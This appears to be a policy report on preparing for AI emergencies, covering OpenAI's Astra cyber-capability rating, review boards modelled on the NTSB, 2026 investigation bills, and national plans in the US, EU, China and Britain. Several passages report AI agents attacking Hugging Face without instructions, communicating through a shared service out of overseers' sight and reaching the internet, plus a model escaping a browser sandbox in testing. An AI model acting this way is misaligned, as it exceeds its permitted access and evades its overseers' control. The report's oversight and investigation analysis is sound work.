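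It is less clear how many repairs will follow. Gold Eagle coordinates work but can't order a company to fix anything, and at its launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day or explained how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Data protection matters because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

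### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating requires safeguards while a model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This rule is useful for case D because a dangerous model can also cause harm from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents showed in July.

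OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another, it found two unknown flaws that the testers had not planted, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers through ordinary disclosure.

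OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI offered Astra widely but tried to keep most users from its most dangerous capabilities. Only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. For everyone else, it relied on model refusals, filters and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity.

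These safeguards are imperfect. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous model. The other layers had to catch the remaining 8.5%. The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI made the final judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable, and its statement of 1 September does not mention any government test of Astra.

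OpenAI designated Astra as Critical 147 days after the Mythos announcement, which gives a rough measure of how long a head start lasts. The two companies use different tests, so the models' abilities are hard to compare exactly, but defenders clearly had only months before a second developer had a model of this kind. Anthropic had also widened access by October, when it introduced three levels for security professionals who pass its checks.

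### A biological capability

The response to Mythos made good use of cyber institutions because the danger was in their field. Software companies already had security teams, maintainers knew what a vulnerability report was, and CISA had a platform for handling such reports. Anthropic also came forward voluntarily, and nobody needed an answer within days. Even with these advantages, open-source repairs fell far behind.

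Most of these arrangements would be missing for a biological capability. The June order defines covered frontier models by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was no better than others at hacking. Gold Eagle and VINCE handle software flaws. NSA and CISA have no particular expertise in disease, and CISA's severity score for the discovery would be close to zero.

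Early access would also achieve less with a model that could design pathogens. A software company can use a hacking model to find and repair flaws in its own software, but a hospital could do little with a model that designs pathogens. Drug makers might use it to design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. The first US authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. Anthropic says a serious software flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Holding back the model, or at least the dangerous skill, would therefore be the main defence for much longer.

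OpenAI offers a precedent for handling this internally. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology, one step below Critical, the company described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, additional security and work with outside experts. In its voluntary September accord with AI companies, the White House also asked them to monitor biological and chemical risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

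A national plan could fill part of the gap by giving developers one number to call about any dangerous capability and deciding beforehand who takes over. For biology, that would be the Department of Health and Human Services, with testers from CAISI and a short list of cleared scientists who can judge the result. They would also need a way to warn DNA suppliers without describing the pathogen, because a detailed warning might help an attacker.

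### An unwilling developer

The June order gives officials no right to test a model if the developer refuses. In June, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join a voluntary review programme that already included OpenAI and Google (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). Meta's delay shows that the government cannot assume every major developer will be taking part when it needs them, though signing late is different from hiding a dangerous result.

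If a developer refused to cooperate, officials could still test its model once it was on sale, but by then attackers could use it too. Before the release, their best source might be an employee, so a plan should include a confidential way for staff to report a dangerous result. Agencies could also ask a more cooperative developer with a similar model to help defenders look for flaws. This would not stop the release, but it would reduce the number of targets. Forcing a delay would depend on disputed legal powers, and officials who learned of the model a week before its release would have little time to argue about them.

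### A foreign developer

American export controls limit what leaves the country, so they are little help against a model built and released abroad. The government might get no warning. Intelligence agencies would matter more here than in the Mythos case, because they might learn about the model before its release, and the NSA could test it as soon as it became available.

Allies would need to know about a dangerous capability quickly, since their hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might be unable to examine an American model early enough to help British defenders, and the United States would lose a second opinion on the model.

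Once maintainers fix a flaw that Mythos found, however, no model can exploit it, whether foreign or domestic. Clearing the backlog of reported flaws is therefore one of the few ways the United States can prepare for the release of a foreign model without anyone else's cooperation.

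## Investigating afterwards: review boards

After an attack has been stopped, someone has to work out why it happened so that other organisations can avoid the same failure. The responders are poorly placed to do this alone, because the investigation must also assess how well they acted. From 2022 to January 2025, the United States had a separate body for such investigations, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). Two bills and one outside proposal from 2026 would create a successor that also covers AI.

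### How the CSRB worked

President Biden created the board with Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial began restarting its pipeline. The order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to convene the board after any significant cyber incident for which agencies had formed a Unified Coordination Group. The president or the Secretary could also request a review at any time. The board could examine incidents at companies as well as at federal agencies, but it couldn't open an inquiry on its own.

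The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) named the board's first 15 members in February 2022. The charter reserved seats for the Defense Department, the NSA and the FBI, among other agencies, according to The Washington Times (2024). Members from outside government included people from Google, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. All members kept their regular jobs, and CISA provided support staff.

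Officials on the board could draw on classified intelligence, while the company experts knew how commercial software and security teams work in practice. But the board had no subpoena power, so it relied on voluntary interviews and on document requests that companies could refuse without penalty. It also could not fine anyone or order anyone to follow its advice.

### What the three reviews found

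The board's first report, in July 2022, examined a serious flaw in the free logging tool Log4j that had become public the previous December. After hearing from nearly 80 organisations, the board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Attackers had exploited it less than many experts feared, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. But the response took a lot of work, and one federal department alone spent 33,000 hours on it.

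There is little public evidence on how many of the 19 Log4j recommendations people followed. Many were for organisations to improve routine habits, such as keeping a list of the software they run, and nobody tracks this across the thousands of organisations involved.

In August 2023 the board reported on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large and well-defended companies. They often persuaded or bribed phone company staff to transfer a victim's number to a phone they controlled, and then received the victim's login codes by text message. The board's main finding was that these simple methods worked because companies relied on weak ways of checking who was logging in. It advised companies to stop using codes sent by text, and asked regulators to make phone companies more careful. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on number transfers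 that November, but it had proposed them in 2021, so the review was at most partly responsible.

The third report, in April 2024, dealt with Chinese hackers who had broken into Microsoft's online email service in 2023. They had obtained a key that let them forge login tokens, and they read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Secretary of Commerce. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

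This report had the clearest effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. He said 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that it was acting on all of them. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft was describing its own progress, which is weaker evidence than an outside check, but customers and Congress could hold it to specific promises.

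The review also led Microsoft to correct a public error. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not amend it until the following March, after repeated questions from the board. OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive suggests that AI developers will make similar mistakes. Outsiders who can keep asking questions are more likely to get those mistakes corrected.

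Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, but this is weak evidence that a board doesn't need one, because the company sells a great deal of software to the federal government and had strong reasons to be helpful. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for subpoena power at *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. According to The Washington Times, he told senators that a subpoena would be a "basic and useful mechanism" in large, complex cases where companies had profits to protect.

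### SolarWinds, conflicts of interest and Salt Typhoon

Executive Order 14028 required the board to start with the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Officials assigned it Log4j instead, and DHS later explained that public and private investigators had already studied SolarWinds closely. This was a reasonable argument about the technical facts, but an official review could also have examined what suppliers and agencies should have done differently. The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft services, and the group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 did the same by another method. A SolarWinds review would have given the board a reason to look at Microsoft's login systems two years earlier, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the 2023 intrusion.

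The people who chose the board's cases also had a stake in them. DHS and its agency CISA had helped respond to SolarWinds, so a thorough review would have had to judge their work.

Company members had different conflicts of interest. Some worked for competitors of a company under review, or sold security products that a finding might make more attractive. Adkins recused herself from the Microsoft review because Google competes with Microsoft, and another member acted as deputy chair. The Washington Times doubted that any board could avoid such conflicts entirely, because security experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

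The problem would be worse for AI, because many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for one of the few frontier developers or own shares in one. A board that excluded them all might not be able to understand the evidence. A board could instead let them explain technical points to investigators but give them no part in deciding the findings.

The board's last case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into at least nine US telephone and internet companies. The hackers collected call records and reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The board had begun its review when, on 20 January 2025, the new administration's acting Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB, and said the aim was to stop the misuse of resources. The board never published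 a report on Salt Typhoon.

Four Democratic senators later asked the next Secretary, Kristi Noem, to bring the board back, citing Salt Typhoon as a reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

The dismissals were easy because the board was based on an executive order. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law, but Congress did not pass it. Even that law might not have protected the members, because the draft kept the board within DHS, and a new Secretary can easily replace members who lack fixed terms.

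### The comparison with air crash investigators

People who want a stronger board usually point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents.

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation, whose rules and inspectors it may have to criticise. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Even so, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, so fixed terms offer less protection in practice than in law. But the NTSB kept working after the dismissal, whereas the CSRB lost all its members in one day.

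Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, point out that the NTSB can subpoena evidence, interview employees and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. For an AI incident, the equivalent of wreckage would be the model's weights, the agents' logs and the test environment. A duty to preserve them matters even more than in aviation, because a developer can delete a log or retrain a model in an afternoon.

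The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents and leaves others to assign blame. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. This makes people more willing to admit mistakes, and the NTSB can still state plainly that a pilot or a manufacturer made one. Like the NTSB, the CSRB had no power to punish anyone, but its reports lacked comparable legal protection.

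The NTSB has about 400 employees, some of whom are always on call to travel to an accident site. The CSRB's part-time members could question witnesses and write recommendations, but they could not spend a month going through 70,000 agent messages.

Airlines and manufacturers send engineers to help the NTSB establish the facts of an accident, but they may not send lawyers and have no part in deciding the cause. A similar rule would suit an investigation involving a frontier AI developer, whose engineers are often the only people who can explain its internal systems.

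The Federal Aviation Administration can turn the NTSB's recommendations into rules for every airline, and the Department of Transportation must answer them within 90 days. No US agency has similar authority over AI developers, so an AI board would rely largely on publicity and the government's power as a customer to get its advice followed. These worked reasonably well with Microsoft but might not with a company that sold little to agencies.

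Herr (2024) told the Senate in written testimony that the United States first set up an air accident investigator in the 1920s, and that the present NTSB emerged only in the 1970s, after long disputes about its size, members and independence. He considered the CSRB an early version that should likewise improve, but the board lasted less than three years.

### Three proposals from 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Two months later, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Arnold and Llerena made their proposal in a newspaper article and have not published it as a bill.

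| | Markey bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent, but coordinates with the Secretary of Commerce | Inside CISA | A federal body, with no location specified |
| Members | Five, with Senate confirmation and five-year terms; at most three from one party | Subject to rules on membership and conflicts of interest; number unclear | Expert staff; no board specified |
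| What triggers a review | Major incidents at federal agencies or other organisations, especially in critical infrastructure | A majority vote of the board, using published criteria | "Clear triggers", still undefined |
| Subpoena power | Yes | None in the sponsors' outline | Yes, for documents and testimony |
| Near-misses | Yes, with voluntary anonymous reporting | None in the sponsors' outline | Not part of the proposal |
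| Status in early December 2026 | Bill before the Senate | Bill before the House | Published article |

Both bills follow the NTSB in keeping investigations separate from legal liability. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Markey's board would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board would also have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov, and could examine failures in the government's own response. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the ROOT CAUSE board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers and that its findings would not make anyone civilly or criminally liable.

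The largest difference is that Markey's board could compel evidence. The ROOT CAUSE Act includes rules on access to information, but neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions subpoena power. If the final text relies on voluntary cooperation, the new board would share one of the CSRB's main weaknesses.

### How each would have handled the Hugging Face attack

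The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could study only the period that OpenAI chose, and not how the company had responded to earlier warnings. A better review would examine, for example, why staff let the test continue on 27 June after seeing agents exchange messages through a shared service.

Markey's board would be best able to answer such questions, because it could subpoena OpenAI's staff and records from May onwards and compare their evidence with Hugging Face's logs. But the board might not be able to take the case. Johnson describes its scope as attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal agency, though a lawyer could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector. ExecutiveGov describes a wider scope that covers non-federal systems in general, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure",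 which would make it easier for the board to take the case.

The bill's near-miss provision might help if the main one failed. The agents apparently left Hugging Face's public models alone, so the board could treat the attack as a near-miss for everyone who downloads them. It would be simpler to add a sentence to the bill covering any uninstructed attack by an AI agent on an outside organisation.

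The ROOT CAUSE board could probably take the case, because its scope includes major cyber incidents linked to AI. A majority of members would have to vote for a review, which protects companies from an overzealous chair, but a divided board might fail to review an important incident. Even if the board voted for a review, it might get no more from OpenAI than METR and Redwood did. Its requests would carry more political weight, and a refusal would look bad, but OpenAI could still choose the dates.

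The board's location inside CISA is another weakness. It remains unclear what CISA did after the attack, and the board would have to question its own host agency to find out. This location also has some advantages, since CISA already has contacts at many companies and can send out an urgent warning if investigators find a flaw that others share. An independent board could get the same benefits by agreeing to pass such findings to CISA immediately.

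The Institute for Law & AI's investigator fits the incident most closely, because the institute proposed it with the incident in mind. It would compel documents and testimony and could hire METR to analyse the transcripts, so the same specialists could work on the government's terms. Arnold and Llerena want each investigation "bound to the incident", which protects a developer from a search through everything it has done. But if the law defined the incident as the three days of the attack, investigators would miss the earlier signs inside OpenAI. The definition should include earlier behaviour by the same models and the company's response to it.

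None of the proposals clearly covers case D, in which a developer finds a dangerous capability and no attack follows. Markey's board could study gaps in federal oversight, which might let it examine how the government handled such a discovery. The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June would have been a good subject, since the government never published its reasons. A board that reviews only hacks would also exclude some other events, such as when an Anthropic model filed visa applications through the State Department's public website without breaking into it.

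### Trade secrets, duplicated inquiries and slow reports

Developers will probably worry most that a compulsory investigation would expose their secrets. The agents' transcripts may describe unreleased models or training methods, and a competitor could learn a lot from them. They may also detail unrepaired software flaws. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for some confidential information. The law already restricts the NTSB's release of trade secrets and bars it from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though it can release the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could likewise see everything and publish selected passages. It should also make the final decision about what to remove, a power that OpenAI held in the Hugging Face review.

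The complaint that investigations duplicate each other is fair. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced questions from a House subcommittee and an investigation by the EU's AI Office, while the Federal Trade Commission was looking into incidents across the industry. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena as saying that several attorneys general were also interested. Each inquiry takes engineers' time away from fixing the problem.

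Republicans at the December House hearing made a related argument, that agencies should use existing laws. Johnson reported that Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where those laws fell short before considering new ones, and Neil Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices. But the commission's job is to decide whether a company broke the law, which gives a company under investigation a strong reason to disclose as little as possible. A safety board would be better suited to examining the human decisions that Chilson blames for the incidents, because employees could explain them without giving prosecutors evidence against themselves.

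Arnold and Llerena propose giving one agency priority to avoid duplicate investigations. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies in most accident investigations, and hands the lead to the FBI when an accident looks like a deliberate crime. An AI board could follow the same rule and collect the technical evidence once. Other agencies could use the original records, but not what employees told the board in interviews. The rule would not bind the EU or state attorneys general, so a developer would still face several inquiries.

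The objection that reviews take too long predates the CSRB. In R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, said in 2021 that the timelines alone would make a "cyber NTSB" almost impossible. She wanted the government to first settle who does what in a response. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued for strengthening the board but acknowledged that inquiries into plane crashes and oil spills can take years.

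The CSRB was faster. It finished the Log4j report within five months of its launch, and its other two reports each took about eight months from the announcement. Even that pace would be slow for AI. If a board had opened an eight-month review on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, the report would have come out in March 2027, more than six months after the company released its much more capable Astra model.

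Many of the lessons would still apply, because they concern the company more than the model. With a new model, the engineer on call still needs authority to stop a test, and senior leaders still need to be told when agents have found a way online. Findings about why a given model misbehaved become outdated sooner, so a board should publish those first. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about 30 days and can make urgent recommendations at any point. On that schedule, an AI board could have published its first findings before Astra's release on 3 September. METR and Redwood, with a small team and a limited remit, published theirs 36 days after OpenAI's admission.

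### Prospects in the new Congress

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the chances of Markey's bill, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto it. The ROOT CAUSE Act already has a sponsor from each party, which may make it easier to pass. Adding subpoena power and a duty to preserve evidence to it would be more promising than starting a third bill.

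Congressional committees may also compete for control. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' authority. A board that coordinates with the Commerce Department and one inside CISA would probably answer to different committees, so deciding where to put the board could become a dispute over which committee oversees it.

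Burlison warned at the December hearing that a rule that takes two or three years to write may arrive after the technology has changed. A developer could improve on the terms OpenAI set in August now, by signing an agreement with outside investigators that lets them choose which dates to examine, interview the staff who handled the alerts, and decide what to publish after removing a short, defined list of secrets. The company could still refuse to honour the agreement after an incident, but it would have to refuse publicly.

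## Choosing where AI emergencies belong in national plans

A government adapting its cyber procedures to AI emergencies has to decide which document will contain the changes. It could add an AI annex to its cyber plan, write a separate plan for AI emergencies, or include AI in its all-hazards plan, the general plan it uses for floods, epidemics and other disasters. The estimates in the table are rough judgements based on comparable efforts, not official figures.

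| | AI annex to the cyber plan | Separate AI emergency plan | AI in an all-hazards plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few planners for some months, plus 10 to 12 duty staff | The same duty staff, plus a new office with its own experts and budget | Little for the text, more for training local emergency managers |
| Time until ready | About six months | One to three years | Months if a revision is already due, otherwise years |
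| Cases it handles | A and C, the theft in B, and D if the danger is hacking | All four on paper | The effects of all four on the public, but not the model that causes them |
| Likely failure | Officials treat every emergency as a hack | The office loses its staff or its disputes with older agencies | Nobody in the room understands the model |

Under any of these designs, someone has to answer the telephone. Staffing one desk day and night, 168 hours a week, takes at least four or five people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for leave. Two desks, one for a specialist in network intrusions and one for a specialist in AI models, would therefore need 10 to 12 people.

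### Extending the cyber plan

The United States is closest to the first design. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their October guidance five months after NIST's workshop on AI incidents, and NIST describes it as progress on the AI Action Plan's request, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies could work this quickly because they built on NIST's existing advice for cyber incidents, which Japan AISI also used as its starting point.

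But the guidance is not an annex to the national plan. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers, but according to TechRadar, none of the outside victims it lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. Under the guidance, legally required cyber reports go to CISA, while developers voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer in a hurry could tell one agency and assume that the others know.

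NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents, which might hold tabletop exercises (MeriTalk). Such exercises would help people learn the procedures, but NIST cannot decide which agency leads a national response.

Delays to the cyber plan could also hold up an annex, since CISA had still not published the final version of its NCIRP update two years after the draft. CISA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department could avoid that delay by signing the annex as an agreement under their existing powers and adding it to the NCIRP later.

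The harder problem is that people who have spent their careers on network intrusions may not know what to do with a report that a model can design a pathogen, even if they respond well when AI agents attack a hospital.

### A separate plan with its own office

Wasil and colleagues make a detailed case for a dedicated body. They divide preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding. Escalation is easy to overlook. In their example, a government staffer receives a worrying report about a model but does not know whom to tell. Even if the report reaches a senior official, the official may dismiss it because they do not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.

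One proposal would create an AI emergency preparedness office to forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in touch with developers, write response plans and alert the president's advisers. Drawing on cyber practice, it would also assign AI specialists to existing reporting channels, such as CISA's incident reporting platform and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and hold regular drills.

Under other proposals, officials would regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, perhaps monthly, since employees often notice a new capability before formal tests detect it. Government auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Planners would agree on what would trigger each emergency plan and write short guides with flowcharts and contact details, modelled on the Department of Transportation's guidebook for emergency responders.

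These additions would help most in case D, where cyber practice offers the least. The paper's evidence is limited. Wasil and colleagues test the government against invented scenarios, which can reveal missing procedures but not how likely the scenarios are. They say they aim for plausibility, not certainty, and they do not estimate what the office would cost.

They model the office on the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, whose history shows the risks of this design. Congress created that office in December 2022, nearly three years after COVID-19 reached the United States, and it opened the following July. By mid-2025 it had almost no staff. A new AI office would also join the existing dispute over which US agency should lead. Wasil and colleagues also suggest, as an initial step, adding AI to the general preparedness system run by the Department of Homeland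 Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

The European Union has separate arrangements for cyber crises and for AI, and it has no single AI emergency plan. In June 2025, EU governments adopted a revised blueprint for cyber crises. National CSIRTs share technical details through one network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each country and prepares information for political leaders. The Council of the EU can coordinate the political response if a crisis is serious enough. The blueprint is a recommendation, and each country stays in charge of its own response.

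The AI Act puts duties on developers. Under the act, the European Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. This power, which US officials lack, could help in case D once a model is on sale. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is less useful against agents that escape from a laboratory.

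The EU's code of practice for developers partly fills this gap. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that developers who sign the code define levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached. These developers also estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond the highest level, which gives officials time to prepare. The code also sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents, the shortest of which is two days.

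The weakness of the European arrangement is that its two systems receive reports of an emergency from different people. If a developer's agents attacked hospitals in Spain and Poland, the hospitals would call their national CSIRTs, while the developer would notify the Commission's AI Office. Each side would have half the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026. European officials could reduce this risk by having the AI Office and the CSIRTs network pass urgent reports to each other within an hour.

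### A place in the plan for all hazards

China's National Emergency Response Plan is often cited as the leading example of the third design. The authorities released its main contents on 25 February 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, network data security and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention.

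That is less than a full set of procedures for AI. The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social security. The text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) lists network, data and information security incidents under accidents, along with industrial and nuclear ones, but does not name AI there. Chinese officials would probably classify an AI emergency by its effects, so an attack on a power grid would count as an accident and an engineered disease as a public health event. This would send the right responders to the victims but would not provide a procedure for stopping the model.

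TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, drafted a detailed guide in December 2024 and issued it the following September. The guide sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories, taken from a national standard, and four levels of severity. It then applies the four phases in China's emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. China has therefore mentioned AI in its national plan and had cyber specialists write the procedure. The guide went from draft to issue in nine months, while the national plan had gone nearly 20 years without a new version, according to a Peking University newsletter.

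Zhang and colleagues argue that China should do more before an emergency starts. They propose that developers be required to test new models for catastrophic risks before registering them for public use, and to maintain a frontier safety policy, which commits a company to specified safeguards if a model reaches a given level of danger. They borrow incident categories, continuous monitoring and vulnerability sharing from cyber practice, add capability thresholds, and suggest that computing providers watch for AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

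This would help with case D, but a threshold is useful only if the company respects it. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. They also report that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate in February 2026. They conclude that governments should make such policies compulsory, but acknowledge that the policies deal mainly with prevention and monitoring, so someone still has to plan the response.

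China's existing system had a small test in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national emergency response team, warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The episode shows that the authorities can warn users and limit a tool quickly. It is weak evidence about case C, because users ran OpenClaw themselves and officials did not have to get a developer to stop it.

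Britain relies on general crisis arrangements supported by specialists. The National Cyber Security Centre helps with serious cyber incidents, and the AI Security Institute tests models that developers give it voluntarily. In an emergency, the department responsible for the affected service normally leads, and ministers meet in the COBR committee if several departments are involved. The committee can call in both specialist bodies, so Britain would not need a new structure to coordinate them.

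British law is also broad enough for case D. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency to include a situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare", such as loss of life or disruption to energy or health services. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations if existing law is inadequate. They did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so using it to stop an AI model would be untested and slow to prepare. It is also unclear which department would lead if a dangerous model had not yet harmed a particular service.

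General plans are best at dealing with effects. A family that loses electricity needs the same supplies whether a storm or an AI agent caused the outage. The British government planned a campaign for late 2026 to help people prepare for anything from natural disasters to cyber threats, with advice on storing food, water and medicine, according to the Russian portal Mail.ru's summary of British press reports.

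The United States already has a model for AI emergency planning in the guide FEMA and CISA published in 2023, their first to help state and local emergency managers plan for the effects of cyber incidents. The guide came seven years after PPD-41, which suggests an AI version might take as long if nobody makes it a priority. CISA has since decided to give less weight to all-hazards work, but it is helping the White House develop a National Risk Register for threats to infrastructure (MeriTalk). Officials could include AI emergencies in the register while they are still writing it.

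### Which design suits which country

For the United States, an annex to the cyber plan is the best place to start. The country has most of the relevant developers and already has teams that help victims. The annex should assign the public effects of an emergency to FEMA and any biological danger to the Department of Health and Human Services. A separate office might be worthwhile later, mainly to watch for dangerous capabilities, but the government should not wait for it before setting up the response.

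A country with no frontier developer will usually be a victim in an AI emergency, and may never have dealt with the company whose agents are attacking it. Its general emergency plan can handle the effects, and its CERT can look for the source. Such a country would gain more from a reliable contact at the developer, or in the developer's government, than from its own plan for shutting down models.

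### When the emergency crosses borders

Suppose an American company's agents are running on rented computers in Ireland and have broken into a hospital in Australia. Australian officials can help the hospital but cannot order the company or the cloud provider to do anything. Irish authorities may be able to act against the computers but know little about the model. The American company can stop its agents and explain what they did, but it may not know about the break-in.

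The breach of Australia's Medicare portal had some of these features. If OpenAI had called CISA instead of writing to a public inbox, CISA could have passed the warning to the Australian counterparts it deals with routinely. But OpenAI would still have taken weeks to notice the breach.

National CERTs already have good links for such messages. Many belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, founded in 1990, and European teams also have the CSIRTs network. They exchange internet addresses, signs of intrusion and details of software flaws, and ask each other for help in taking harmful servers offline. Sharing works because the information is technical and the recipient can check it, so a CERT can act on a warning from another country without much trust in that country's government.

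The same links would be less useful for sharing a transcript of an agent's reasoning, which might contain trade secrets, or the weights of a dangerous model. Police seeking evidence can use the 24-hour contact points created by the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. A country preparing a formal request can use them to ask another country to have computer data preserved in the meantime. About 80 countries have joined the convention, but China has not.

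CERTs could extend their existing links to cover AI incidents with little extra work. Each government would name a duty officer for AI incidents, and each developer would report to the officer in its home country. That officer would pass the affected addresses and stolen credentials to the victims' CERTs within hours, leaving out confidential details of the model.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that officials had announced plans for the channel before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. The ambition was modest, and President Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*,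 2026).

The official statements give very few details about how the channel will work. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The American statement covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese statement covers "AI incidents". The two terms mean the same thing for now, but their meanings could diverge if the United States adopts a narrower definition of super intelligence.

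The channel would mainly help prevent a mistake about intent. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. In an early call, American officials could explain that the agents were acting without instructions and describe how to block them. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt this, since a government caught spying might say the same. The caller should therefore include addresses and other technical details that the recipient can check at once.

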